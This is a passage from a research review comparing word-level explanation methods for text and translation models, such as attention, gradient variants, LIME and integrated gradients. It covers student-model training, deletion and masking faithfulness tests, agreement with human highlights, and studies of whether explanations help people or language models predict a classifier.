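| 1.5-entmax | 0.7152 | 0.7807 | 0.7163 |
| None | 0.7781 | 0.7768 | 0.8002 |

With sparsemax, the all-layers explanation raises the correlation by 0.047. With a softmax, it lowers it by 0.037.

The teacher's map should be the same in both cases, because all-layers attention weights the teacher's heads equally and both functions turn equal numbers into equal coefficients. But the student learns its own coefficients, and the choice of function affects how it can combine its heads to match the map. The 0.085 difference therefore seems to come entirely from the student.

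Sparsemax might help because the student can match the map with a few heads and leave the rest free for other work. But 1.5-entmax can also set coefficients to zero, and it gave the worst result for this explanation, so sparsity alone doesn't account for the pattern. The choice of function hardly matters for last-layer attention, perhaps because the student then combines only 12 heads.

If Fernandes and colleagues had used a softmax throughout, none of their attention explanations would have beaten the baseline on this task at this training size. They chose the function that worked best with attention maps and did not report the same test for gradient maps, where a different function might have worked better.

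Their main results on this task also contain a counterexample to the objection. Gradient L2 helped more than all-layers attention with 4,200 and with 8,400 examples, so a student that uses attention can evidently learn more from a different kind of explanation.

### Maps inserted into a translation model

The machine translation study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, posted in March 2026, covers more methods. They took maps from two teachers, Marian-MT with 74 million parameters and mBART with 610 million, and combined them with the student's attention logits in the encoder. The student had Marian-MT's architecture but started untrained, and it learned from 220,000 sentence pairs per language.

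The table shows the gains in BLEU points over a student without maps when the experimenters multiply the logits by the map, usually the most effective of their four ways of combining them. In the first four columns the student has to reproduce a human translation into English, and in the last column Marian-MT's own translation:

| Method | German, Marian-MT | French, Marian-MT | Arabic, Marian-MT | German, mBART | French, Marian-MT's output |
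|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 | +12.9 | +29.5 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 | +25.3 | +29.6 |
| Layer gradient × activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 | +6.2 | +23.1 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 | +2.7 | +22.5 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 | +2.4 | +9.5 |
| Gradient L2 | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 | +2.3 | +20.1 |
| Gradient × input | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 | +2.1 | +8.8 |
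| Grad-SHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 | −1.2 | +5.3 |

Value zeroing replaces one token's value vector with zeros and measures how much the representations of other tokens change. Like attention weights, it is based on the attention mechanism, but it also takes the values into account. This matters for mBART, whose attention falls mostly on the last token of the source sentence. With mBART as the teacher, value zeroing helped the student about twice as much as attention did on German.

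Layer gradient × activation is gradient × input computed at the encoder's last layer. When the student predicts Marian-MT's output from French, this change of layer alone raises the gain from 8.8 to 23.1 points.

The comparison between attention and gradients is hard to interpret because Nourbakhsh and colleagues average attention and value zeroing over all layers, but take the other gradient scores from the first layer. Some of attention's advantage may therefore come from the deeper layers. The researchers also reduce each gradient vector to its length, even for gradient × input and integrated gradients, so no method can show whether a word counts for or against a translation.

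The content of the maps matters, since random maps lowered BLEU by two to three points and maps that linked words in the same positions lowered it by about three to four. But these students keep the maps at test time, so the gains can also reflect answers leaked through the maps.

In one example, the human translation of a German sentence is "I thought that would be the end of it." Without maps, the student wrote "I thought it was finished." With value-zeroing maps, it wrote "I thought this might be the end of it." Both of the student's versions convey the meaning, so the map seems to have given the student a hint about the reference's wording. In the last column of the table, the reference is the teacher's own output, so the maps can reveal exactly what the student has to predict.

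Nourbakhsh and colleagues also inserted the maps into the student's cross-attention, which has the same format because it links the translation to the source sentence. Multiplying this cross-attention by Marian-MT's attention maps lowered BLEU on French by 7.2 points, while integrated gradients raised it by 4.7. This is evidence against format being decisive, since attention maps should then have done especially well. The researchers suspect that the maps become misleading once the student's translation departs from the reference, because each column still refers to a fixed word of the reference.

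### Do students benefit most from maps they can reproduce?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues propose that the better a transformer can reproduce a map, the more the map helps. They trained a separate small transformer, the Attributor, to predict each method's maps from the source sentence and its translation. For each word of the translation, they counted how many of the map's three highest-scoring source words the Attributor recovered.

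Methods with a higher recovery rate also brought larger BLEU gains, with a correlation between 0.88 and 0.97 depending on the language and on how the experimenters combined the map with the student's attention. How closely the Attributor matched the whole map, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, predicted the gains poorly. The top few words seem to matter most, which fits the small benefit that Pruthi and colleagues found from full attention scores with 2,000 reviews.

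This seems to support the objection, because the Attributor produces its maps with an attention layer and should be able to imitate attention maps easily. But the correlation might reflect noise as much as format. A noisy map is hard to reproduce in any format and would teach a student little, and the most helpful maps were also the most concentrated on a few words. Each correlation is also based on only eight methods.

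An explanation can be easy to reproduce without helping the student. A method that always marked the same position, for example, would be trivial to copy but would teach the student nothing. Of all the maps from mBART, the Attributor reproduced attention most accurately, because the last source token nearly always had the highest score, but value zeroing helped the student more in all three languages.

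Training a second Attributor without attention, such as an LSTM, would help to separate the two accounts. If attention maps are less noisy than gradient maps, they should be easier for both networks to reproduce. If the advantage comes from their format, it should shrink or disappear for the LSTM, as attention's lead over integrated gradients did with the BiLSTM students.

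## Do tests of faithfulness and agreement with human highlights give the same ranking?

The two kinds of test give only partly the same ranking. On film reviews, attention does well both when experimenters delete the words it marks and when they compare those words with human highlights. Gradient × input comes last among the four main methods on both, while the order of gradient L2 and integrated gradients varies by test. Most faithfulness tests leave out transformer attention, so there is less evidence for its lead than there is about gradients.

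### How often the methods pick the same words

Any two methods mostly pick different words. Pruthi and colleagues marked the top tenth of the tokens in each film review and measured how many of attention's picks each method shared:

| Method | Overlap with attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 30% |
| DeepLIFT | 25% |
| Integrated gradients | 24% |
| Layer conductance | 22% |
| Gradient × input | 17% |
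| LIME | 15% |
| Random tokens | 10% |

In a 200-token review, each method marks 20 tokens. Attention and gradient L2 share about six of these, compared with two expected by chance. The largest overlap between any two methods is 49 percent, between integrated gradients and its extension, layer conductance. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention and gradients might agree on the top few words even if their full rankings differ, but here the two methods agree only weakly on the top words.

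A small overlap between the tokens two methods pick doesn't prove that either method is wrong. Suppose 60 tokens in a review matter equally, and each method picks 20 of them at random. All the picks are correct, but on average the methods share only a third of them. To choose between methods, experimenters have to test the tokens each one picks.

### Deleting and keeping the marked words

Two common tests run the classifier again on part of the text. Let $f$ be the classifier's probability for the label it predicted, $x$ the full text and $e$ the marked words:

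$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(e),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus e)$$

Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the marked words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the marked words are gone, so higher is better. For the Iran review, which the classifier calls negative with a probability of 0.82, the results might look like this (the other numbers are invented):

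| Marked word | Probability from that word alone | Sufficiency | Probability without that word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| disappointed | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

"Disappointed" scores slightly better on sufficiency, because almost any sentiment classifier would classify that word alone as negative. Only comprehensiveness shows that the label depended on "Iran".

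Pruthi and colleagues computed both scores for their BERT teacher:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Layer conductance | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gradient L2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Random tokens | 0.29 | 0.04 |

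Attention again beats integrated gradients, which beats the two simple gradient methods. Gradient × input does worse than random tokens on sufficiency. The label code scores the same as random tokens on both tests.

LIME comes first on both tests, although it barely helps BERT-base students. It deletes random words, records how the classifier's output changes and fits a linear model to the results. Pruthi and colleagues attribute its lead to this method, because the testing also uses text with words deleted.

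LIME also accounts for much of the disagreement with the student experiment. For BERT-base students with attention regularization, the rank correlation (τ) between student accuracy and comprehensiveness over the seven methods is about 0.29, calculated from the published ranks. Without LIME, it rises to 0.73. Pruthi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.39 for the two tests across all students and tasks, with the control explanations included.

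### Masking more and more words

A single cut-off such as 10 percent is arbitrary. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, instead masked 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the classifier's performance at each step. Their measure is the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means performance drops sooner, as it should if the highest-scored tokens matter most.

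They tested two ways of reducing gradient × input to one number per token. One averages the products over the embedding dimensions, which ranks tokens in the same order as the usual dot product. The other takes the length of the list of products, so positive and negative products cannot cancel. These are the areas for BERT:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
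| Gradient L2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient × input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion (masking one token at a time) | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

Gradient L2 beats the averaged version of gradient × input in all three columns and in all six results for two older types of network. The length version of gradient × input does about as well as gradient L2, so multiplying by the embedding does not explain the averaged version's weaker results. They seem to come from cancellation or from ranking by signed scores.

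For BERT on film reviews, no method clearly beats a random order. These results are noisy, since the test set has only 199 reviews and the area for gradient L2 has a standard deviation of about 9 across five separately trained models.

### Texts unlike any the classifier has seen

All these tests run the classifier on damaged text. A review without its top words is often ungrammatical, and the classifier's prediction may change because of the damage as well as the missing information. Masking the words raises the same problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that models such as BERT are usually pretrained with only 12 or 15 percent of tokens masked, and may lose the ability to handle masks when fine-tuned on a new task.

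They solve this by training the classifier on masked text from the start. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all of it. They also use a statistical test to check whether the masked test texts produce internal activations like those from the masked validation texts.

They applied this to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 16 datasets. Explanations that work by masking tokens were generally more faithful than gradient explanations. Atanasova and colleagues had found that occlusion was among the weakest methods, so training on masked text may reverse the order. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their models and whether they recalculated scores after each round of masking. Still, the reversal is a reason to distrust rankings from ordinary classifiers, because those rankings may partly reflect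 how each classifier handles masks.

### Optimizing the test itself

Zhou and Shah raise a different problem. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness need only the classifier and a ranking of the words, so a program can search for the ranking with the best score. They average each measure over every possible number of deleted or retained words:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x\text{ without its top } l\text{ words})\big]$$

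Here κ is comprehensiveness and L is the number of words. Sufficiency uses the same formula but keeps only the top $l$ words. A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try, so their program builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.74 with a RoBERTa classifier on sentences from film reviews, compared with 0.68 for LIME, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.33 for gradient L2 and 0.22 for a random ranking. It also had the best sufficiency. There would be no reason to use any other method if these scores fully measured the quality of an explanation.

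Zhou and Shah accept much of that conclusion. They found no strong evidence that the search exploited quirks of the classifier, and the search also did well on tests with known answers. But they add that anyone can construct a test on which a chosen method scores best, for example by measuring the distance to that method's own output. A method can also be optimized for student accuracy, which is how SMaT learns its attention maps. Ranking first is therefore stronger evidence of a method's quality when the method was not designed for the test.

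### Planting words that decide the label

Experimenters can choose which words matter to a classifier instead of guessing. Bastings and colleagues insert artificial tokens into copies of real texts and label each copy by a rule about those tokens. They add the copies to the training data, making it 20 percent larger, and train a classifier on all of it. If this classifier correctly labels nearly all new texts containing planted tokens, while one trained only on the original data does no better than chance, the planted tokens must determine the first classifier's labels for those texts.

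They used three rules. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides. The score is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, counting one or two places depending on the rule. These are the results for long film reviews:

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
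|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, gradient L2 finds nearly all the planted tokens and gradient × input finds about half. For the LSTM, gradient L2 finds on average only one token of each pair, and the other methods do better on ordered pairs. A method that passes the easiest test can fail a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, the score for gradient × input falls from 1.00 to 0.35. Integrated gradients uses the mask token as its reference for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

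Each figure comes from a single trained model. A planted token also has far more influence than most words in a real review, where the sentiment is spread over many phrases. The test shows that gradient L2 is good at finding one or two tokens that decide BERT's prediction, but not that it would correctly rank twenty mildly important words, which is closer to what a student model needs.

### Masking words and retraining

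Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, keep the original texts and retrain the classifier instead. They mask the 10 percent of tokens with the highest importance scores in every text, train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance. They then compute new scores from that classifier, mask another 10 percent and repeat until no words are left. Because each new classifier trains on masked texts, the masked texts it is tested on resemble its training data.

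Computing new scores each time accounts for redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier might rely on "great" alone. Once "great" is masked, the next classifier can learn to use "liked", and a faithful method should then give "liked" a high score.

The final score compares the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. It is 100 if the first round of masking destroys all useful information, 0 if the method does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. The table shows five of the eight datasets:

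| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient L2 | LSTM: gradient × input | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient L2 | RoBERTa: gradient × input | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
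| Hospital notes (diabetes) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Artificial reasoning questions | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

With RoBERTa, gradient L2 scores higher than gradient × input on all eight datasets, although the uncertainty is large for the hospital notes and some of the artificial questions. Integrated gradients scores higher than gradient L2 on the first three datasets in the table and lower on the other five. With the LSTM on film reviews, gradient L2 is barely better than chance, and attention is close to the best method.

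Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is the most faithful for every model and task. They also found that the largest drops in performance usually came from the first 10 or 20 percent of the tokens, and that the rankings were noisier after that. This fits the finding that students did better with integrated gradients when experimenters marked fewer tokens.

Retraining has two drawbacks. First, the scores describe a type of classifier trained on a task, not the particular classifier someone wants explained. Second, masking can leak the label. If a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains signals a positive review, and the retrained classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

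They did not score attention for RoBERTa because there is no single accepted way to combine its heads. The tests by Atanasova and colleagues and by Bastings and colleagues omit attention. The deletion scores from Pruthi and colleagues are therefore the only ones here that compare attention with gradients in a transformer, and they come from one classifier on one task.

### Comparing the scores with human highlights

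Fernandes and colleagues measured plausibility on film reviews in which people had highlighted the reasons for the label. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Explanation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention, SMaT | 0.73 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.68 |
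| Gradient L2 | 0.65 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 |

Picking the single attention head that best matches the human highlights gives 0.75, so SMaT comes close without using any highlights. Integrated gradients and gradient × input score only slightly above chance. Their scores may be similar because the study used an all-zero reference for integrated gradients.

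The human ranking partly matches the faithfulness rankings for film reviews:

| Test | Model | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the marked words | BERT | attention, integrated gradients, gradient L2, gradient × input |
| Finding planted tokens | BERT | gradient L2, integrated gradients, gradient × input |
| Masking and retraining | RoBERTa | integrated gradients, gradient L2, gradient × input |
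| Matching human highlights | ELECTRA | attention (all layers), gradient L2, integrated gradients, gradient × input |

Part of the variation may come from the models and from the different references for integrated gradients, so the table does not isolate the effect of the test.

The plausibility ranking matches the student results from the same study more closely, at least at some training sizes. With 1,000 reviews, the six explanations come in almost the same order in both (τ = 0.87). τ is 0.73 with 2,000 reviews but only 0.20 with 500, where gradient × input helped students despite matching human highlights poorly.

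Fernandes and colleagues take the good match for SMaT as evidence that student accuracy is a good proxy for plausibility. That would be partly a drawback for a test meant to show how well an explanation conveys the teacher's behaviour, because human-like highlights may only help students recognize sentiment.

For translation quality, people had marked which words were wrong. Gradient L2 matched these marks best for words in the source sentence, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.66 for SMaT, and it was the only gradient method that helped students on this task. Integrated gradients (0.62) and gradient × input (0.61) also matched the marks better than last-layer attention (0.54), but they made students worse, while last-layer attention made little difference. For images, three volunteers ranked the explanations by how well each one matched their own reasons. They placed SMaT first and attention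 from all layers second, ahead of gradient × input and integrated gradients.

### Why a match with people does not show faithfulness

A classifier may not use the words that people would highlight, as with "Iran" and "disappointed". In a real case cited by Bastings and colleagues, BERT classifiers learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful explanation would mark the rating, even though people might mark the reviewer's complaints.

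Experiments by Atanasova and colleagues show a similar mismatch. They measured agreement with people by average precision, which is high when an explanation ranks the human-highlighted words near the top. For BERT on film reviews, gradient L2 scored 0.188, compared with 0.079 for random scores. But in their masking test on the same task, gradient L2 did no better than a random order.

They also computed explanations for untrained networks with random weights. On film reviews, gradient L2 agreed with people almost as well for an untrained LSTM as for a trained one (0.106 against 0.108). On sentence pairs, agreement was 0.410 for the untrained LSTM, 0.502 for the trained one and 0.297 for random scores. More than half of the trained LSTM's advantage over random scores was therefore there before training and cannot reflect anything it learned about the task.

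Newer work on language models still measures faithfulness and agreement with human highlights separately. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes two frameworks, published in 2025 and 2026, for testing highlights on several properties. The 2025 framework also covers explanations that score pairs of words or phrases, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. Scoring each word separately can't show that the classifier relied on the match between the two names.

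## Do these explanations help people or language models predict a classifier?

There is little evidence that word-level explanations help people or language models predict a text classifier. In tests that withhold explanations for the new inputs, neither group became reliably better after seeing explained examples. But the people and models in these tests learn from only 10 to 40 such examples, while the students in the two main experiments train on at least 500. Most of the studies with people are also too small to detect a gain of two or three points.

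### People with 16 or 40 examples

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of their classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw LIME or one of four other kinds of explanation, such as a series of edits that flips the label. None of the five used gradients or attention, so the study provides little evidence about how those two compare.

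On the film-review sentences, participants predicted the classifier's output correctly 62.7 percent of the time without explanations. Explanations changed this by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The gain with LIME was 1.0 point, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −8.6 to +10.6, so LIME could have raised or lowered accuracy substantially.

On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by a significant 11.3 points. One possible reason is that every record has the same fields, so what participants learn about a field from one record applies directly to the next. A new review, by contrast, mostly uses different words. Some participants also said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to make predictions.

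Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the classifier's prediction, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions of the classifier's output. Such ratings may therefore be a poor substitute for testing what people learn from an explanation.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar study that included attention. Thirty crowdworkers in three groups each read 60 film reviews. For 40 of the reviews, one group saw highlights from attention, one from LIME and one from a random choice of words. The workers then predicted the BERT teacher's label for the other 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen random highlights were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for attention and 68 percent for LIME. None of the differences was significant, and Pruthi and colleagues report no group without highlights.

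The teacher had misclassified half of the test reviews, so to score this well the workers must have given the same wrong label as the teacher on over a third of those. Reviews that BERT misclassifies may also be hard for people.

If the groups were equally large, each average comes from 200 predictions, and the six-point gap between random highlights and attention is about 1.3 standard errors. In the student experiment, attention raised the BERT-base student's accuracy by 2.4 points with 1,000 reviews. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that small in people, an experiment would need about 5,700 predictions per group, or nearly 290 workers making 20 predictions each. Even this assumes that each worker's predictions are independent.

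### Editing reviews to change the prediction

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people a more active way to learn. Their 173 participants tried to predict the outputs of classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, while the BERT classifier was right 89.8 percent of the time, so the participants had few useful intuitions of their own to mistake for the classifier's behaviour.

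Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews to reduce forgetting. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's label. They then had three minutes to edit the review until the label flipped, without changing the experience it described, and could watch the prediction change as they typed. Highlights appeared while they edited training reviews but not test reviews. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw predictions for about 225 different texts.

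These are the results for BERT, in percent:

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Highlights from a linear student | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same highlights and a list of cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

The first column covers all 30 reviews, because participants always guessed before they saw any highlights. None of the explanations significantly improved these guesses.

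The same was true of a linear classifier. Highlighting words according to its weights is faithful by construction, yet it raised the share of correct guesses only from 53.1 to 54.5 percent. People may therefore learn little from 20 reviews even when the explanations are perfectly faithful.

Integrated gradients found words that mattered to BERT. While the highlights were visible, participants flipped 23.6 percent of the labels, significantly more than the 15.0 percent flipped without explanations. Once the highlights were removed, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point, so participants learned little from them that they could use on reviews without highlights. Inattention probably does not explain this, because participants edited highlighted words far more often than chance would predict.

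The most useful explanations came from a student model. Arora and colleagues had BERT label about 13,700 additional hotel reviews and trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model matched BERT's labels on 88.2 percent of those reviews. Participants who saw the linear model's highlights and its 20 strongest cue words for each label flipped 31.6 percent of the test reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for participants without explanations. Participants who saw only the highlights flipped 21.3 percent, but that gain was not statistically significant.

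The list of cue words may have remained useful after it disappeared from the screen because it summarizes thousands of predictions, whereas a gradient map describes only one review. But the list did not help participants guess the label. Someone who knows a few cue words can insert or delete them without knowing how the classifier weighs a dozen cues that favor different labels. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could simulate a linear model of property prices with two inputs but not one with eight.

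### GPT-4 with ten examples

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the predictor, which allowed testing on far more questions than people could answer. GPT-4 had to predict how two smaller language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 could not succeed just by knowing the facts.

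For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions, the smaller model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and an explanation of each answer. It received no explanation for the test question itself. Each attention or integrated gradients explanation listed the 25 tokens with the largest scores.

The benchmark compares probabilities instead of counting correct labels. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the smaller model's probability and GPT-4's prediction, so lower is better. This can give a different verdict from simulation accuracy:

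| Model's probability of "yes" | Predicted probability | Same answer? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | 0.12 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | no | 0.003 |

Simulation accuracy would count the first prediction as correct and the second as wrong, although the second is much closer. These are the average divergences on the benchmark:

| Explanation | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
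|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Neither method improved GPT-4's predictions on average. Explanations that the smaller models wrote themselves didn't help either. A logistic regression trained on numerical representations of the questions came close to GPT-4, with divergences of 0.11 and 0.09.

Mills and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, by having it predict an artificial linear model whose workings they knew. A rough description of which phrases mattered, and in which direction, lowered the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore apply a general rule when someone states it. This doesn't show that it can work out such a rule from ten lists of tokens, which is much harder.

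The lists also leave out information that GPT-4 would need. They rank tokens by absolute score, so a token that pushed the model towards "yes" looks the same as one that pushed it towards "no". Some test questions also contain phrases that never appear in the training questions. A list may show that the applicant's previous job mattered, for example, but not how the model will answer when the job is new.

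Ten people made the same kind of predictions on part of the benchmark, each working for 40 hours. Overall, no type of explanation clearly helped them either, though token lists helped on questions about hiring. GPT-4 predicted the models better than the people did on almost every topic.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

Language models can already recognize sentiment, which makes them poor substitutes for a student that is learning about one particular classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, describes this problem in experiments on six text classification datasets. Four language models, with up to 15 billion parameters, each received 20 texts labeled by the classifier, with or without explanations, and then predicted its labels for 20 new texts. As in the crowdworker study, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts.

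Word-level explanations significantly improved the predictions of only one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, and the gain was small. They made no significant difference for two other models and significantly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. When a prompt gave only the task and the category names, most answers still matched those from prompts with examples and explanations.

On IMDb, the models' answers matched the true sentiment labels almost every time but matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 percent of the reviews, about as often as the true labels did. The crowdworkers matched the classifier on 68 to 75 percent of film reviews with the same balance, possibly because they made more of the classifier's mistakes themselves. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

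The models generally scored lower when told to imitate a classifier even if they disagreed with it. Explanations helped most with categories that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This supports the idea that the models mainly solve the task themselves and benefit less from explanations when it is easy. It doesn't prove that they ignore the explanations, and larger models that reason before answering might use them better.

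The same experiments compared ten methods of scoring words, using Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor. LIME came first, but it led the other methods by an average of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was significant, so these results don't support ranking the gradient methods. The comparison did not include attention or gradient L2; all its gradient methods multiplied gradients by the input.

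### When the predictor also sees explanations in the test

Explanations look more useful when the predictor also receives them for the new inputs. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained models to imitate the pretrained transformers BERT and BART on two tasks. SNLI involves judging whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and FEVER involves judging whether evidence supports a claim.

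They added the explanations to the text in two ways. One puts symbols around the marked tokens and numbers them by importance, while the other lists the tokens after the text. The table shows how many points of F1 the explanations added:

| Model and task | How the text shows the tokens | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | symbols | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| BERT, SNLI | list | +1.6 | +3.7 |
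| BERT, FEVER | symbols | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| BERT, FEVER | list | +4.4 | +1.9 |
| BART, SNLI | symbols | +1.5 | +5.9 |
| BART, SNLI | list | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| BART, FEVER | symbols | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| BART, FEVER | list | +1.5 | +0.3 |

Attention leads in all four FEVER results, and integrated gradients leads in three of the four SNLI results. Each method adds 2.2 points on average across all eight results. For BART on SNLI, switching from symbols to a list reverses which method leads, even though the tokens are the same.

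Sun and colleagues also tested explanations that link a phrase in one part of the input to a phrase in the other. These added about 4 points on average, whether they came from attention or from integrated gradients. The integrated gradients version is applied to the attention links between tokens, which makes the two methods harder to separate. Both tasks require comparing two texts, unlike classifying film reviews, so it makes sense that links help more than separate words.

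Some of the gains may come from explanations leaking the label. The paper argues that they cannot do this because they contain only words from the input, but the choice of words can itself hint at the label, as Jethani and colleagues showed for methods including integrated gradients.

Sun and colleagues justify using trained models by citing Pruthi and colleagues as evidence that automated simulation scores correlate strongly with human studies. The cited study does not support this claim. Attention clearly beat LIME for its trained students but not for its crowdworkers, and the strong correlation it reports comes from trained students alone.

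### Sentences and isolated words

An explanation can help a language model predict another model much more when it highlights a sentence than when it highlights a token. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how three other language models would each answer a question about a passage, after seeing the passage and that model's answer to a different question about it. Naming the most important sentence for the earlier answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points. Naming the most important token changed it by −1.1 to +0.6 points.

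GPT-5-mini had the full passage either way, so the marked sentence added emphasis but no new text. But a sentence contains many more words than a token, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of marking a sentence rather than tokens from the effect of marking more text. Still, marking three tokens instead of one brought little benefit.

This result may not carry over to gradients and attention on film reviews, because the task was question answering and the scores came from changing parts of the passage and observing the effect on the answer. Still, the result suggests one reason for the weak results with token lists. A person or a language model may not be able to tell why "only" mattered in a review without seeing the words around it.

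Explanations in full sentences have done better in some tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations that language models wrote for their own answers helped both people and other language models predict those models' answers to related questions. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted more of the answers without explanations.

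### From ten examples to a thousand

These findings are consistent with the gains of trained students. Suppose a classifier has learned a quirk about a word that appears in one review out of 100. Ten examples have only about a 10 percent chance of including the word, and 40 have about a 33 percent chance. A training set of 1,000 reviews would include it about ten times, often enough for a student to learn from the highlights even if some of them are wrong. Training also adjusts the student's parameters after each batch of reviews, while a person has to remember the quirk and GPT-4 has to infer it from a single prompt.

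The linear student in the hotel study needed thousands of BERT's predictions to find the cue words, but people could then use the finished list after only 20 training reviews. Word-level explanations might help people more if a program first combined many of them into such a summary.

Explanations may also help trained student models learn the task itself, a benefit that people and language models cannot get. People and large language models can usually judge a film review's sentiment before the experiment starts. The student models that Fernandes and colleagues trained were still learning to do this, and explanations may have helped them learn it without teaching them anything specific to the teacher.

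To find out what the explanations taught the students, experimenters could score the trained students on equal numbers of the teacher's correct and incorrect predictions, as in the crowdworker study. If attention explanations still helped, the students would have learned something about the teacher's errors; otherwise, the explanations would mainly have taught them to classify film reviews.
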